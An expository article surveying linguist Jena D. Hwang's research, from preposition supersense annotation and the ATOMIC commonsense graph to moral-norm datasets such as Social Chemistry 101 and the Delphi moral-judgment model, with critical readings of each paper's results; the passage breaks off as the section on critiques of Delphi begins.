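# Jena D. Hwang's work on commonsense, moral norms and plural values in AI

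## From linguistics to commonsense knowledge for machines

Jena D. Hwang is a linguist and research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Washington State. She studies how people express meaning in language and how to represent that meaning in a form computers can use. She earned a joint doctorate in linguistics and cognitive science at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2014, under the computational linguist Martha Palmer. Her dissertation won one of the four Robert J. Glushko Dissertation Prizes of 2015, from 51 nominated theses, according to the university's *CU Doctoral Graduate and Postdoctoral Fellow Jena Hwang Wins Cognitive Science Society Prize* (2015). On her personal page, Hwang lists a postdoctoral post at the Center for Study of Indigenous Languages of the West and a research post at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. She then joined Ai2's Mosaic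 team, where she works on commonsense reasoning.

That page is undated, and its list of papers ends in 2023. Her profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, lists Ai2 as her organisation and has 17 papers, the newest from April 2025. Hwang writes that she wants to understand "how humans communicate and express meaning via language" and to represent it in ways that help machines reason about the world. More specific claims are found only in the papers, and since she wrote nearly all of them with others, those claims belong to the teams.

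### Verbs and prepositions

Hwang began with sentences whose meaning cannot be predicted from the dictionary definitions of their words. A well-known example is "Sally sneezed the napkin off the table", which Ungerer, Antal and de Almeida, in *Sneezing the napkin off the table*, trace to a 1995 book by the linguist Adele Goldberg. The verb "sneeze" does not normally take an object or describe moving something, but English speakers understand at once that the sneeze moved the napkin. Goldberg attributes the meaning of motion to the sentence pattern, which linguists call the caused-motion construction.

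Her dissertation was about this pattern. In *Criteria for Identifying and Annotating Caused Motion Constructions in Corpus Data* (2014), Hwang, Zaenen and Palmer use the example of a crowd that laughed a clown off the stage. A program that looks up "laugh" finds a verb of non-verbal communication and misses that the clown left. The researchers sorted such sentences into semantic types and wrote guidelines for annotators, the people who label examples for a dataset. They planned to use the labelled sentences to train and test classifiers, and the definitions to extend VerbNet, a lexicon that groups English verbs by meaning and grammar.

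Prepositions raise a similar difficulty far more often. "At" marks a place in "at 123 Main St.", a time in "at 7pm" and a weapon in "robbed at gunpoint". With Nathan Schneider of Georgetown University and others, Hwang worked on a set of broad labels, called supersenses, for every such use in a text. The first version had 75 labels and allowed each preposition exactly one. Annotators applied it to all 4,250 prepositions in a 55,000-word collection of online reviews, but they chose inconsistently when two labels fit. In "I cared about the strategy", the strategy prompts an emotion, which calls for the label Stimulus, but "about" normally introduces a Topic, as in "I read about the strategy".

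*Coping with Construals in Broad-Coverage Semantic Annotation of Adpositions* (Hwang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2017) proposed giving each preposition two labels. The scene role is the part that the phrase plays in the situation, and the function is what the preposition itself usually expresses. When the two differ, the speaker has presented the situation from a particular angle, which linguists call construal. "The works by Puccini" and "the works of Puccini" both name Puccini as the creator, but "by" presents him as an agent and "of" as a source. Other languages do this too. A Hindi speaker who feels hot uses a marker that normally goes with the recipient of something, as if the heat had come to her.

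The revised scheme is SNACS, the Semantic Network of Adposition and Case Supersenses. ("Adposition" covers prepositions and their counterparts that follow the noun; case markers include the English possessive.) Schneider, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Comprehensive Supersense Disambiguation of English Prepositions and Possessives*, illustrate it with a man and his employer:

- In "Vernon works at Grunnings", the scene role is an organisational tie and the function is a location.
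- In "Vernon works for Grunnings", the scene role is the same, but the function is a beneficiary, since Vernon works on the firm's behalf.

With two slots to fill, the team no longer needed a special label for every overlap and cut the inventory from 75 labels to 50. They annotated 5,455 prepositions, possessives and similar items. Role and function coincide in 3,702 of them and differ in the rest, about a third, so construal is common. In the English guidelines, *Adposition and Case Supersenses v2*, Schneider, Han and colleagues (2017) hope that the labels will prove universal, and they also considered Hebrew, Hindi, Korean and German.

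A remark in the 2018 paper points towards Hwang's next subject, commonsense knowledge. The paper notes that no verb in "Vernon is with Grunnings" specifies how the two are connected, so annotators have to rely on context and on what they know about the world.

### A graph of everyday knowledge

Commonsense knowledge consists of everyday facts and expectations, for instance that someone who skipped breakfast may run out of energy. People rarely state it, so a program that learns from text finds little of it spelled out. One remedy is a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which each entry links two items by a named relation. In *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) built one with 1.33 million entries. Hwang is first author, and she and Bhagavatula are credited as equal contributors.

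An entry consists of a head, a relation and a tail. For example, the relation xWant (what X wants afterwards) links the head "X runs out of steam" to the tail "to get some energy". Of the 23 relations, nine concern social life, such as what a person intends or how others react. Seven concern physical things, such as where bread is found or what it is made of, and seven concern events and their order, causes and obstacles.

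Most of the social entries came from an earlier graph, ATOMIC. The team also paid online crowdworkers to write new entries. The largest new relation, ObjectUse, has about 166,000 entries. It covers ordinary uses, such as holding popcorn in a popcorn bucket, and odd but feasible ones, such as wearing the bucket as a hat at a costume party. HinderedBy has about 107,000 entries and records what could stop an event. For example, an allergy could stop someone from adopting a cat. The team took another 172,000 entries from ConceptNet, an older graph with 3.4 million English entries. They left out dictionary-style facts, such as that a mango is a fruit, because language models already reproduce those easily.

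Three crowdworkers judged the accuracy of each of 3,000 randomly drawn entries per graph. They accepted 91.3% of the new graph's entries as true or likely, compared with 88.5% for ATOMIC and 88.6% for ConceptNet. The difference from ATOMIC was not statistically significant. TransOMCS, a graph of 18 million entries that software had extracted from web text, scored 41.7%.

The team acknowledged at the outset that no hand-built graph will cover every situation, and they wanted theirs to serve as training material too. Antoine Bosselut and others introduced the training method, COMET, in 2019. It takes a language model already trained on ordinary text and trains it further on entries from the graph, so that the model produces the tail when given a head and a relation. For example, given "take a nap" and the relation Causes, the model can produce "have energy". It can also produce tails for heads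 that are not in the graph.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with heads kept out of the training data. Crowdworkers accepted 84.5% of the tails from a COMET model built on BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and a few examples in its prompt, scored 73.0%. The smaller GPT2-XL scored 36.6% without training on the graph and 72.5% with it. The gain was largest where the team had looked for gaps. For HinderedBy, raters found 1.3% of the answers plausible from GPT2-XL without that training, and 85% from the BART-based model.

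The comparison with GPT-3 partly measured familiarity with the format, because the small model had trained on a large part of the graph while GPT-3 had only a handful of examples. It therefore doesn't show that the small model held more knowledge. The team also suggested that a language model may already hold the knowledge but lack a way to express it, in which case COMET training provides that way more than it adds facts. Data quality still mattered, since models trained on the error-ridden TransOMCS did slightly worse on its test entries than GPT2-XL did without such training.

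### Letting GPT-3 write the entries

If a large language model holds the knowledge already, people may not need to write it all out. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, with Hwang as fourth author, had GPT-3 produce the graph. Knowledge distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on material from a larger one, the teacher. In the usual form the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising the cross-entropy

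H = −Σ P(y) log Q(y),

where P(y) is the probability that the teacher gives to an output y and Q(y) is the student's. For a language model the sum runs over every possible string of text, which nobody can compute. The team therefore drew samples from the teacher and trained the student on those. The samples are sentences, hence "symbolic", and people can read them and throw out the bad ones.

The work went in stages:

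1. **Events.** The researchers picked 100 good events from the human-written graph and put ten at a time, numbered, into a prompt. GPT-3 continued the list. This gave 165,000 different events, where the human-written graph had 6,200.
2. **Inferences.** For each event and each of seven relations about causes and effects, a smaller version of GPT-3 generated ten tails. The wording of the prompt carried the relation. For xNeed, which covers preconditions, it ended with "For this to happen, X needed to". After the removal of duplicates and fragments, 6.46 million entries remained.
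3. **The critic.** Crowdworkers judged 10,000 of these entries, and the team used the judgments to train a classifier that predicts whether a person would accept an entry. It rejects clumsy events as well as inferences that do not follow, such as that X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt.
4. **The student.** GPT2-XL, about a hundredth the size of GPT-3, trained on whatever passed the critic.

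The critic's strictness was adjustable, and stricter settings left fewer but better entries. The last column of the table gives the score of a GPT2-XL model trained on each collection and tested on completing entries for unfamiliar events.

| Training material | Entries | Entries that raters accepted | Trained model's answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written graph, same seven relations | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
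| GPT-3 output, no critic | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3 output, moderate critic | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3 output, strict critic | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

GPT-3 scored 73.3% on the same completion test, lower than even the student model trained without a critic. West and colleagues did not establish why, but they suggested that some of GPT-3's mistakes are lost during distillation and that specialising may help a model. They estimated that the machine-written graph cost about $6,000, compared with a conservative estimate of $40,000 for the human-written one.

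They also concluded that the machine-written graph was more diverse, which is true overall but not for some relations. For xReact, the relation that records how a person feels after an event, GPT-3 produced over a million entries with only about 2,000 different tails, while the human-written graph has about 12,000 different tails in 62,000 entries.

The paper describes its pipeline as not requiring human-authored knowledge. That is slightly overstated, since people wrote the seed events and the examples in the prompts, and supplied the judgments used to train the critic. Those judgments were the same kind of crowd ratings later used to measure quality, so a high score means that ordinary raters find the entries acceptable. But the pipeline did save human labour, and Hwang and several of the same colleagues took distillation further in I2D2, a system for producing general statements about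 everyday things.

### What fluent output proves

GPT-3 wrote fluently, but raters rejected nearly one in five of its entries until a separate model judged them. Three papers from 2023 examined this gap between writing well and being right. All three tested models that are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date.

Peter West, who led the distillation project, is also first author of *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), and dblp's bibliography page *Jena D. Hwang* lists Hwang as sixth author. The team hypothesized that when a person and a model produce equally good output on a task, the person will score higher on tests of understanding by a sizeable margin. They reasoned that people usually need understanding before they can produce expert work, while a model trained to reproduce expert text may learn only to produce it.

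They tested understanding in two ways. In the selective test, a model that could write an answer had to pick the right one from a set of candidates. On ten of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at writing answers but lost to them at picking; on seven, both models did. The difficulty of the wrong options mattered a lot. On XSUM, a news summarisation dataset, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong summaries were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high throughout. The 19% is an extreme case, since the drop was much smaller on the only other language dataset with specially made hard options.

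In the interrogative test, models answered questions about text they had just produced. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends building a house spent years "sketching designs", then answered that they had sketched only one design. People who read the models' texts answered such questions more accurately than the models did. Testing the hypothesis properly requires a comparison with people answering questions about their own writing, but the researchers assumed those people would score near-perfectly and didn't measure it. The image experiments are weaker support because Midjourney made the pictures and other systems interpreted them, so a failure does not show that a system misunderstood its own work.

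In a smaller study, *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator*, Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues (2023) returned to linguistics, Hwang's first field. They asked GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to produce Abstract Meaning Representations, graphs that show who did what to whom in a sentence. The models got the format right and often identified the main event, but almost none of their analyses were entirely correct, even when the prompt included worked examples.

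*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined tasks in which every step has to be right. Hwang is tenth of the 16 authors. The team wrote each problem as a computation graph, a diagram in which points are intermediate results and arrows show which results are used to compute others. Multiplying 7 by 49 by hand, for example, means working out 7 × 9 = 63, writing 3 and carrying 6, adding the 6 to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34, and then joining the 34 and the 3 to make 343. Larger numbers make the graph deeper and wider, so the team used its depth and width to measure difficulty. They did the same for logic puzzles and for a problem about choosing numbers from a list.

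ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. On larger problems, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training on fully written-out working (a "scratchpad") gave the same result, as did continuing to train long after the scores had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for one run.

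When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a problem size absent from the training data, 82.3% of their correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps. Correct answers were also more common when parts of the same calculation had appeared in training. The team concluded that the models were matching memorized fragments rather than using a general method of multiplication.

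They also showed mathematically how errors accumulate. If each step has an independent probability ε of going wrong, the chance that all n steps are right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one error per hundred steps on average, a 100-step calculation is entirely correct about 37% of the time. For a process that feeds each result into the next step, they showed that as the number of steps grows, the chance of a wrong answer rises to at least 1 − c/(c + ε), where c is the maximum chance of recovering from a mistake. If recovery is much rarer than error, failure is almost certain. If c equals ε, the formula guarantees a failure rate of only one half.

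Success therefore depends heavily on how often a model makes mistakes and whether it can correct them. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 differ from earlier systems here because they work through long chains of steps before answering and can check and redo a step. They now complete long mathematical proofs and large programming jobs correctly, which is far harder than multiplying three-digit numbers. Dziri and colleagues had written that telling a model to work step by step could not overcome the basic difficulty, which was too pessimistic as a forecast for language models. Their suggestion of adding planning and repeated refinement was closer to what happened. Their finding that a correct final answer is weak evidence of a correct method does not depend on the older models' scores.

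## Recording social norms and their exceptions

The knowledge graph that Hwang and her colleagues published in 2020 has relations for what people want, feel and do next, but none devoted to whether others would approve. Some of the same researchers collected that information in *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), which started from the idea that unspoken norms explain much of what people do. In slides for a talk on the project, Forbes and colleagues showed how two language models continued a story about a roommate who used a blender at 5am. In GPT-2 XL's version, the narrator was amazed that such a thing was possible, while in GPT-3's the narrator banged on the door and yelled for quiet. One pair of outputs is weak evidence, and the larger model already produced a normal reaction, but that reaction makes sense only to someone who knows that running a blender at that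 hour is rude.

### Turning a norm into data

The basic unit of the dataset is the rule of thumb, a sentence that joins a judgment ("it is rude") to an action ("to run a blender at 5am"). Crowdworkers read about 104,000 short descriptions of situations and wrote 292,000 rules in response, just under three per situation. The descriptions came from the advice column Dear Abby, a collection of very short everyday stories, and two Reddit forums. One forum is for confessions, and in the other, AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

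Workers then broke the rules down by 12 attributes, which gave over 4.5 million labels and short descriptions. They marked how good or bad the action is, what share of people would probably agree, how strongly the culture pushes for or against it, and whether it is legal. They also labeled the moral concern involved, such as care or fairness. Recording these judgments separately is useful because they often differ. For example, breaking a promise to a friend is usually legal, but most people disapprove of it.

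One situation in the dataset is wanting to call the police on one's neighbours, and one rule for it is "It is expected that you report crimes." Reporting crimes is legal, and most people would approve of it. Someone else could write a rule in the same format saying that it is unkind to get neighbours into trouble over something small, and most people would probably agree with that too. The two rules conflict, and the description doesn't include what would settle the matter, which is whether the neighbours are dealing in stolen goods or playing loud music.

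The format can record such conflicts, but the data often lack them. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reused about 30,000 of the AmITheAsshole situations. Many had only a few rules, and in most of those cases the rules supported only one side. The researchers had to write rules for the other side by replacing judgment words with their opposites.

Forbes and colleagues also trained language models to write rules of thumb, using the labels to steer them. The models wrote relevant rules for situations absent from the training data, and some of these rules may have been new. The models did not learn to choose between conflicting rules, because the labels describe each rule separately and don't record which one should prevail.

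### Stories with two outcomes

A rule of thumb also leaves out why someone might want to break it. Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, with Hwang as third author, asked crowdworkers to choose one of three rules from Social Chemistry 101 and write a story around it. Each story has seven sentences, which in one case run roughly as follows:

- **Norm:** People should keep their pets on a leash.
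- **Situation:** James takes his energetic border collie on long walks.
- **Intention:** He wants to tire her out so that she is calm at home.
- **Moral action:** He walks her on the leash for an hour.
- **Moral consequence:** She flops down exhausted when they get home.
- **Immoral action:** He lets her run loose while he walks.
- **Immoral consequence:** She jumps on a passer-by, who threatens to call animal control.

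Both actions achieve what James wants, so a model cannot distinguish them by whether he succeeds. The team also told writers to avoid loaded words such as "steal" when describing the actions. It kept 12,000 of about 14,000 stories.

In the classification task, a model had to label an action as moral or immoral. The team tested RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify texts, on several test sets. One contained only stories whose actions avoided the 100 words most typical of either kind of action. On that set, RoBERTa was right 79% of the time when it saw the action alone, 88% when it also saw the norm, and 92% with the situation and intention added. Adding the consequence raised accuracy to 99%, but that figure is misleading because writers tended to give moral actions happy endings and immoral ones unhappy endings. The model could therefore rely on the tone of the last sentence. The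 rise from 79% to 92% is better evidence that the model used the norm and its context.

Writing an action was harder than recognising one. BART almost always wrote a coherent action when given the norm, situation and intention. Of its actions, 81% fulfilled the intention, but only 66% followed or broke the norm as requested. The team raised the second figure to 89% by chaining several models. The first model drafted ten actions, and a classifier chose the best. Other models predicted that action's likely consequence, and a further model used the prediction to write new actions, from which the classifier chose again.

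A similar selection step raised the share of plausible consequences from 77% to 84%. When models had to state the norm explaining the difference between two actions, raters found at most 74% of their norms relevant, and the norms were less varied than those people had written. The models were also worse at writing immoral actions than moral ones. Emelin and colleagues suspected this was because most of the text the models had learned from describes people following the rules.

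In these stories, "immoral" means that the action breaks the chosen norm. The team left out controversial norms, and the format doesn't allow for a character who breaks a rule for a good reason. A model trained only on such stories would learn that letting a dog run loose is wrong, but not that fenced dog parks are an exception.

### "Unless" and "especially if"

Philosophers and early AI researchers studied such cases as defeasible inference, which means drawing a conclusion that is reasonable given what is known but that new information can overturn. In everyday reasoning, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will assume that Tweety flies, then drop the assumption on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In classical logic, by contrast, a valid conclusion stays valid no matter what facts are added.

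Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, again with Hwang as third author, turned this into a dataset. Each example has a hypothesis H, usually a premise P, and an update U that is consistent with the premise. Using Pr for how likely a person would find something, the two kinds of update are:

Weakener: Pr(H | P, U) < Pr(H | P)

Strengthener: Pr(H | P, U) > Pr(H | P)

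*NLI under the Microscope* (2025), a later paper that uses the dataset, gives the example of people sitting around a rectangular table. They are probably in a work meeting, but learning that they are toddlers makes this less likely.

The team drew on three existing datasets. SNLI pairs short descriptions of scenes with possible conclusions, the older ATOMIC graph covers everyday events, and Social Chemistry 101 supplied about 10,000 rules of thumb. For these rules, the rule is the hypothesis and there is no premise. Crowdworkers added an "especially if" clause to strengthen a rule or an "unless" clause to weaken it. For example, the rule that it is good to respect your parents gets stronger if they want what is right for you, and weaker if they are abusive. Five workers handled each rule, which gave about 96,000 updates. For a norm, "more likely to be true" has to mean something like "more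 acceptable to the person judging", since observation can't confirm a norm as it can a claim about a scene.

Models then had to tell weakeners from strengtheners and, in a separate task, write an update of the requested kind. Crowdworkers judged whether the written updates had the intended effect.

| Source of the examples | RoBERTa telling them apart | People telling them apart | GPT-2 XL's updates that worked | People's updates that worked |
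|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (SNLI) | 81.6% | 83.6% | 64.4% | 83.5% |
| Everyday events (ATOMIC) | 78.3% | 78.2% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Social norms | 86.2% | 87.6% | 68.2% | 86.6% |

RoBERTa's near-human scores partly reflect workers' writing habits. The model still identified an update's type correctly 71.6% of the time when given the update without its norm, whereas always choosing the more common type would have scored 51.6%. Rudinger and colleagues therefore put more weight on the writing task.

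GPT-2 XL produced some good exceptions. For the rule that it is rude to point out someone's weight problem, one model offered the case in which you are their nutritionist. Other outputs were backwards. When prompted for a circumstance that would make it more clearly wrong to kill an animal, a model wrote that you are trying to save the life of a child. For about a third of the norms, GPT-2 XL offered at least one identical sentence as both a strengthener and a weakener, so its output was often relevant to the norm but didn't distinguish between strengthening and weakening it. BART repeated sentences in this way for nearly all the norms.

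The test measured whether an exception worked, but not whether a model would find the exceptions that matter most. That is a serious gap for anyone applying such a model to norms, because a long list of minor exceptions is little help if the important one is missing. Explaining exceptions was also difficult. In *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*, Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues (2021) trained a model to explain why an update strengthens or weakens a conclusion, but it gave mostly trivial reasons. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022), a system that asks for missing context before a moral judgment, reused the terms "weakener" and "strengthener".

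### Why "birds fly" survives penguins

General facts about the world have exceptions too, and people often state these facts without mentioning the exceptions. Linguists call a statement like "birds fly" a generic, meaning a general statement without a quantifier such as "all" or "most". One penguin refutes "all birds fly" but not "birds fly". People even accept some generics that are false of most members of the group. They agree that sharks attack swimmers, although most sharks never do, because the trait is dangerous and they associate it strongly with sharks.

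A program that treats a generic such as "birds fly" as a strict rule will conclude that penguins fly. To avoid this error, it needs both generics and their exceptions. Hwang was second author on one project about generics and another about exceptions.

Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022) produced the generics in *I2D2*. The earlier distillation project had relied on GPT-3, but this time the team wanted to find out whether the much smaller GPT-2 XL could write good generics. They used GPT-3 only to help expand the list of topics.

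On its own, GPT-2 XL tended to produce rambling text, so the team gave it openings such as "Generally, a bicycle has" and constrained how it could continue. During generation, a search algorithm called NeuroLogic heavily penalised any continuation that broke set conditions. The continuation could contain at most one function word, such as "in" or "of", and could not use connectives such as "although" or repeat the topic. This method produced about 16 million short statements, many of them false.

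As in the earlier project, a critic trained on crowdworkers' judgments, about 12,000 this time, then filtered the statements. In the last step, which the team called self-imitation, they trained GPT-2 XL on its own statements that the critic had accepted, then used it to generate a new batch. The share of its statements that were accurate before filtering rose from 45% to 58% after one round of this training and to 62% after two.

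Raters accepted over 90% of the small model's statements after the critic had filtered them, compared with 82% of GPT-3's and 76% of a sample from GenericsKB, an older collection that software had extracted from text. Without the critic, they accepted only 62% of the small model's statements, so most of its advantage came from a filter trained on thousands of human judgments, which GPT-3 did not have. The version of GPT-3 tested, text-davinci-001, is also several generations old, and Bhagavatula and colleagues warned that newer models might do better. The 2022 experiment showed that a small model with good filtering could beat a much larger one on a narrow task.

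For the exceptions, Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Penguins Don't Fly*, took 653 of these generics and sorted them by how the property relates to the thing. Flying is strongly associated with birds without being essential to them. The team wrote such a generic as

bird(x) ∧ fly(y) ⇒ can(x, y),

and an exception to it as

bird(x) ∧ fly(y) ∧ ¬can(x, y),

which is true when x stands for penguins. Where the property is essential, no member of the group lacks it, and the exception is an alternative property instead. The team's example is that stars produce radiation but also light, an awkward choice because light is itself radiation. Weaker generics, such as "cars have radios", allow both sorts of exception: newer cars may have no radio, and cars may also have CD players.

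These forms served as templates. To find an exception to "birds can fly", the system looked up kinds of bird in ConceptNet or asked GPT-3 for some. It then gave GPT-2 the generic, a linking word such as "however" and the opening "Penguins can't", and required the completion to contain "fly" or a form of it. One classifier removed false or vague results, and others checked that the rest were exceptions or confirming cases. This left 6,297 exceptions and 12,562 confirming cases out of 52,768 candidates.

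Exceptions were much harder to write than confirming cases. Raters accepted 63% of the system's top-ranked exceptions and 91% of its top-ranked confirming cases, compared with 52% and 76% for GPT-3 with three worked examples in its prompt. This result is also from 2022. The team aimed to beat an ordinary use of GPT-3, not the best possible one, and GPT-3 had supplied many of the subtypes, such as kinds of bird, that their own system used.

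Allaway and colleagues also tried filtering the exceptions with a standard inference classifier, keeping only those it labelled as contradicting the generic. The share of good top-ranked exceptions rose from 63% to 84%. The filter helped because the classifier consistently treated generics as if they began with "all". This is a mistake because generics allow exceptions, so "penguins can't fly" does not contradict "birds can fly".

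The team left out generics about people, such as those about professions or nationalities, because the system might have produced stereotypes. They therefore did not test their method on the statements closest to social norms.

### Whose judgments these are

All five datasets consist of short English texts. Of the 130 people who wrote Moral Stories, 98.5% lived in the United States and 77% were white. Emelin and colleagues give the figures for Social Chemistry 101 as 94% and 89%. The workers who vetted the I2D2 generics were in North America, and the team warned that the statements mostly reflect what people there take for granted.

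Emelin and colleagues said they were studying descriptive morality, meaning people's own judgments of how others behave. Rudinger and colleagues likewise asked readers to treat their updates as describing social norms, not prescribing them. On this view, the label "bad" means that a worker disapproved, and a model's accuracy measures how well it predicts such workers' judgments, not whether the workers were right or whether people elsewhere would agree. Both questions became more pressing when Social Chemistry 101 and *Moral Stories* became part of the Commonsense Norm Bank, the training data for Delphi, a model that gave moral verdicts to anyone who typed in a question.

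## Delphi: predicting moral judgments, and the dispute over it

Delphi's verdict on "killing a bear" is "it's wrong". Adding "to save a child" changes it to "it's okay", and adding "to please a child" instead leaves it at "it's wrong". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced the system in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* in October 2021, alongside a public demo, and revised the paper in 2022. Their peer-reviewed account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

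Hwang is listed second among the 2025 paper's 18 authors. According to its statement of contributions, Liwei Jiang led the design and development with Hwang and others. Jiang and Hwang evaluated Delphi's verdicts and its uses inside other systems. Hwang also advised on compiling the training data and on a test for social bias, and was one of nine people who wrote the paper.

### From rules of thumb to verdicts

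The Commonsense Norm Bank consists of 1.7 million short texts paired with moral judgments. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry 101 and 144,000 from *Moral Stories*. The rest come from Social Bias Frames, a set of social media posts labelled for offensive implications, and ETHICS, a benchmark of clear-cut everyday cases.

The team used templates to turn this material into two kinds of question and answer:

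- **Yes/no items (478,000).** The rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" gets the answer "yes, it is kind". The team also reversed the judgment, to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and paired that with "no, it is kind".
- **Free-form items (about 1.2 million).** A situation gets one of three labels (good, bad or up to the individual) and a phrase such as "it's rude". The team added context to many actions, rephrased some as questions and varied the grammar.

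One rule could therefore produce several items. The 1.7 million total includes these variations, so the number of separate human judgments is much smaller.

Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had trained T5-11B further on commonsense questions to make UNICORN, and the Delphi team then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank. The commonsense training made little difference. On free-form items, Delphi chose correctly between "bad" and "not bad" 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a version without that training.

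### The appeal to Rawls

Jiang and colleagues call their work descriptive, as *Moral Stories* does. It aims at statements such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", not at the normative claim that abandoning babies is bad. They trace the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 presenting many people with moral cases and looking for patterns in their judgments. They argue that crowdsourcing and language models make this possible on a large scale.

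The Delphi researchers started from examples instead of principles for two reasons. First, general principles often conflict in particular cases. For example, when the truth would hurt a loved one, the rule against lying conflicts with the rule against hurting people. Second, researchers who pick the principles build in more of their own values than those who collect other people's judgments.

Rawls later changed his method because widely shared judgments can be prejudiced. By 1971 he held that ethics has to work "from both ends", using principles of justice and common opinion to correct each other. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. The team acknowledges that Delphi covers only the half that starts from common opinion.

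### How well the predictions matched

On test items from the Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues report 92.8% accuracy for Delphi and 60.2% for GPT-3, but the detailed scores in the 2022 revision show that these figures measure different things. Delphi's is the share of its written verdicts that crowdworkers found plausible, while GPT-3's is its accuracy at choosing a label. When GPT-3 also wrote verdicts, with 30 worked examples in its prompt, crowdworkers found 82.8% of them plausible. On that measure, Delphi leads by ten percentage points.

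GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on a huge number of items with the same sources and format as the test, while the GPT models were given at most 30.

A harder test used 259 situations that the team wrote by adding or changing context, as in the bear example. Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi was right on 88.7% of them. They report a lead of 16.1 percentage points over GPT-3, but that is for GPT-3 with 30 examples. GPT-3 did better with only three, at 75.4%, which cuts the lead to 13.3 points. In one case, both models disapproved of mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi changed its verdict for someone living in the middle of nowhere.

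These comparisons are out of date, since GPT-3 dates from 2020 and GPT-4 from 2023. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compared people with six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had 590 participants compare pairs of answers to 12 published moral cases, three of them from *Moral Stories*. The participants judged the answers on five skills, such as spotting the morally relevant facts and weighing them. No model did significantly worse than people on any skill, and GPT-4o did better on four, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer for each case.

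In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. Delphi was not among the six models compared, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones. The contrast still matters for Delphi's scores, because its test items were short phrases in which someone had already selected the relevant facts.

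### Errors and attempted repairs

By the 2022 revision, the public had sent the demo more than four million queries. Delphi handled many of them well, but it misjudged others, including "black people walking towards you at night" and "mass genocide for greater good". The team also reported that Delphi called genocide "okay" if it creates jobs, and torturing a cat "okay" if others don't see it. It judged practising drums "okay" at 12:15pm and "rude" at 12:30pm.

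By late 2021 the site carried a notice that its outputs "should not be used for advice for humans". The team later withdrew a feature that ranked two actions against each other. In 2022 they said the demo was strictly for research and warned against treating Delphi as a moral authority.

To measure bias, the team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them. It failed most often for groups defined by wealth or class (6.1%) and never for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failure rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original failures may therefore come from ambiguity, since "have the right" can also describe the rights people enjoy in practice.

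The team then paid annotators to correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the demo, many of them about race, gender or other identities. Delphi+, a new version also trained on these corrections, failed on 0.7% of the original statements.

A second repair, the hybrid system, added explicit rules. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the description into parts and uses GPT-3 to paraphrase it.
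2. It collects judgments of the whole, the parts and the paraphrases from Delphi. It also applies rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". COMET supplies likely causes and consequences, which help determine which rules apply.
3. It links every pair of judgments that contradict each other. The judgments and links form what the team calls a moral constraint graph.
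4. It drops some of the conflicting judgments and takes a majority vote among the rest.

To decide what to drop, the system maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, subject to xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

Here xᵢ is 1 if judgment i is kept and 0 if it is dropped, and wᵢ is its weight. The second sum covers the conflicting pairs, and xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if at least one judgment in the pair is dropped. Dropping a judgment thus lowers the total by its weight and raises it by one for each conflict this resolves. Delphi's verdicts on the whole description and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all other judgments have a weight of 1, so the rules override Delphi's main verdict only when several judgments conflict with it.

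Delphi rated "mass genocide for greater good" neutral, but it rated two paraphrases and "mass genocide" alone negative. The rule against killing also produced negative verdicts, and the hybrid's final verdict was negative. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the demo and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. The gain on the difficult queries is modest, but the graph also lets a person see which judgments led to a verdict and change a rule. The team chose Gert's principles as a demonstration and did not endorse them over others.

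### The objections and the replies

Soon after the demo appeared, Talat, Blix and colleagues argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that the project was mistaken, whatever its error rate. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), they broadened the argument and called any such model "unsafe at any accuracy".

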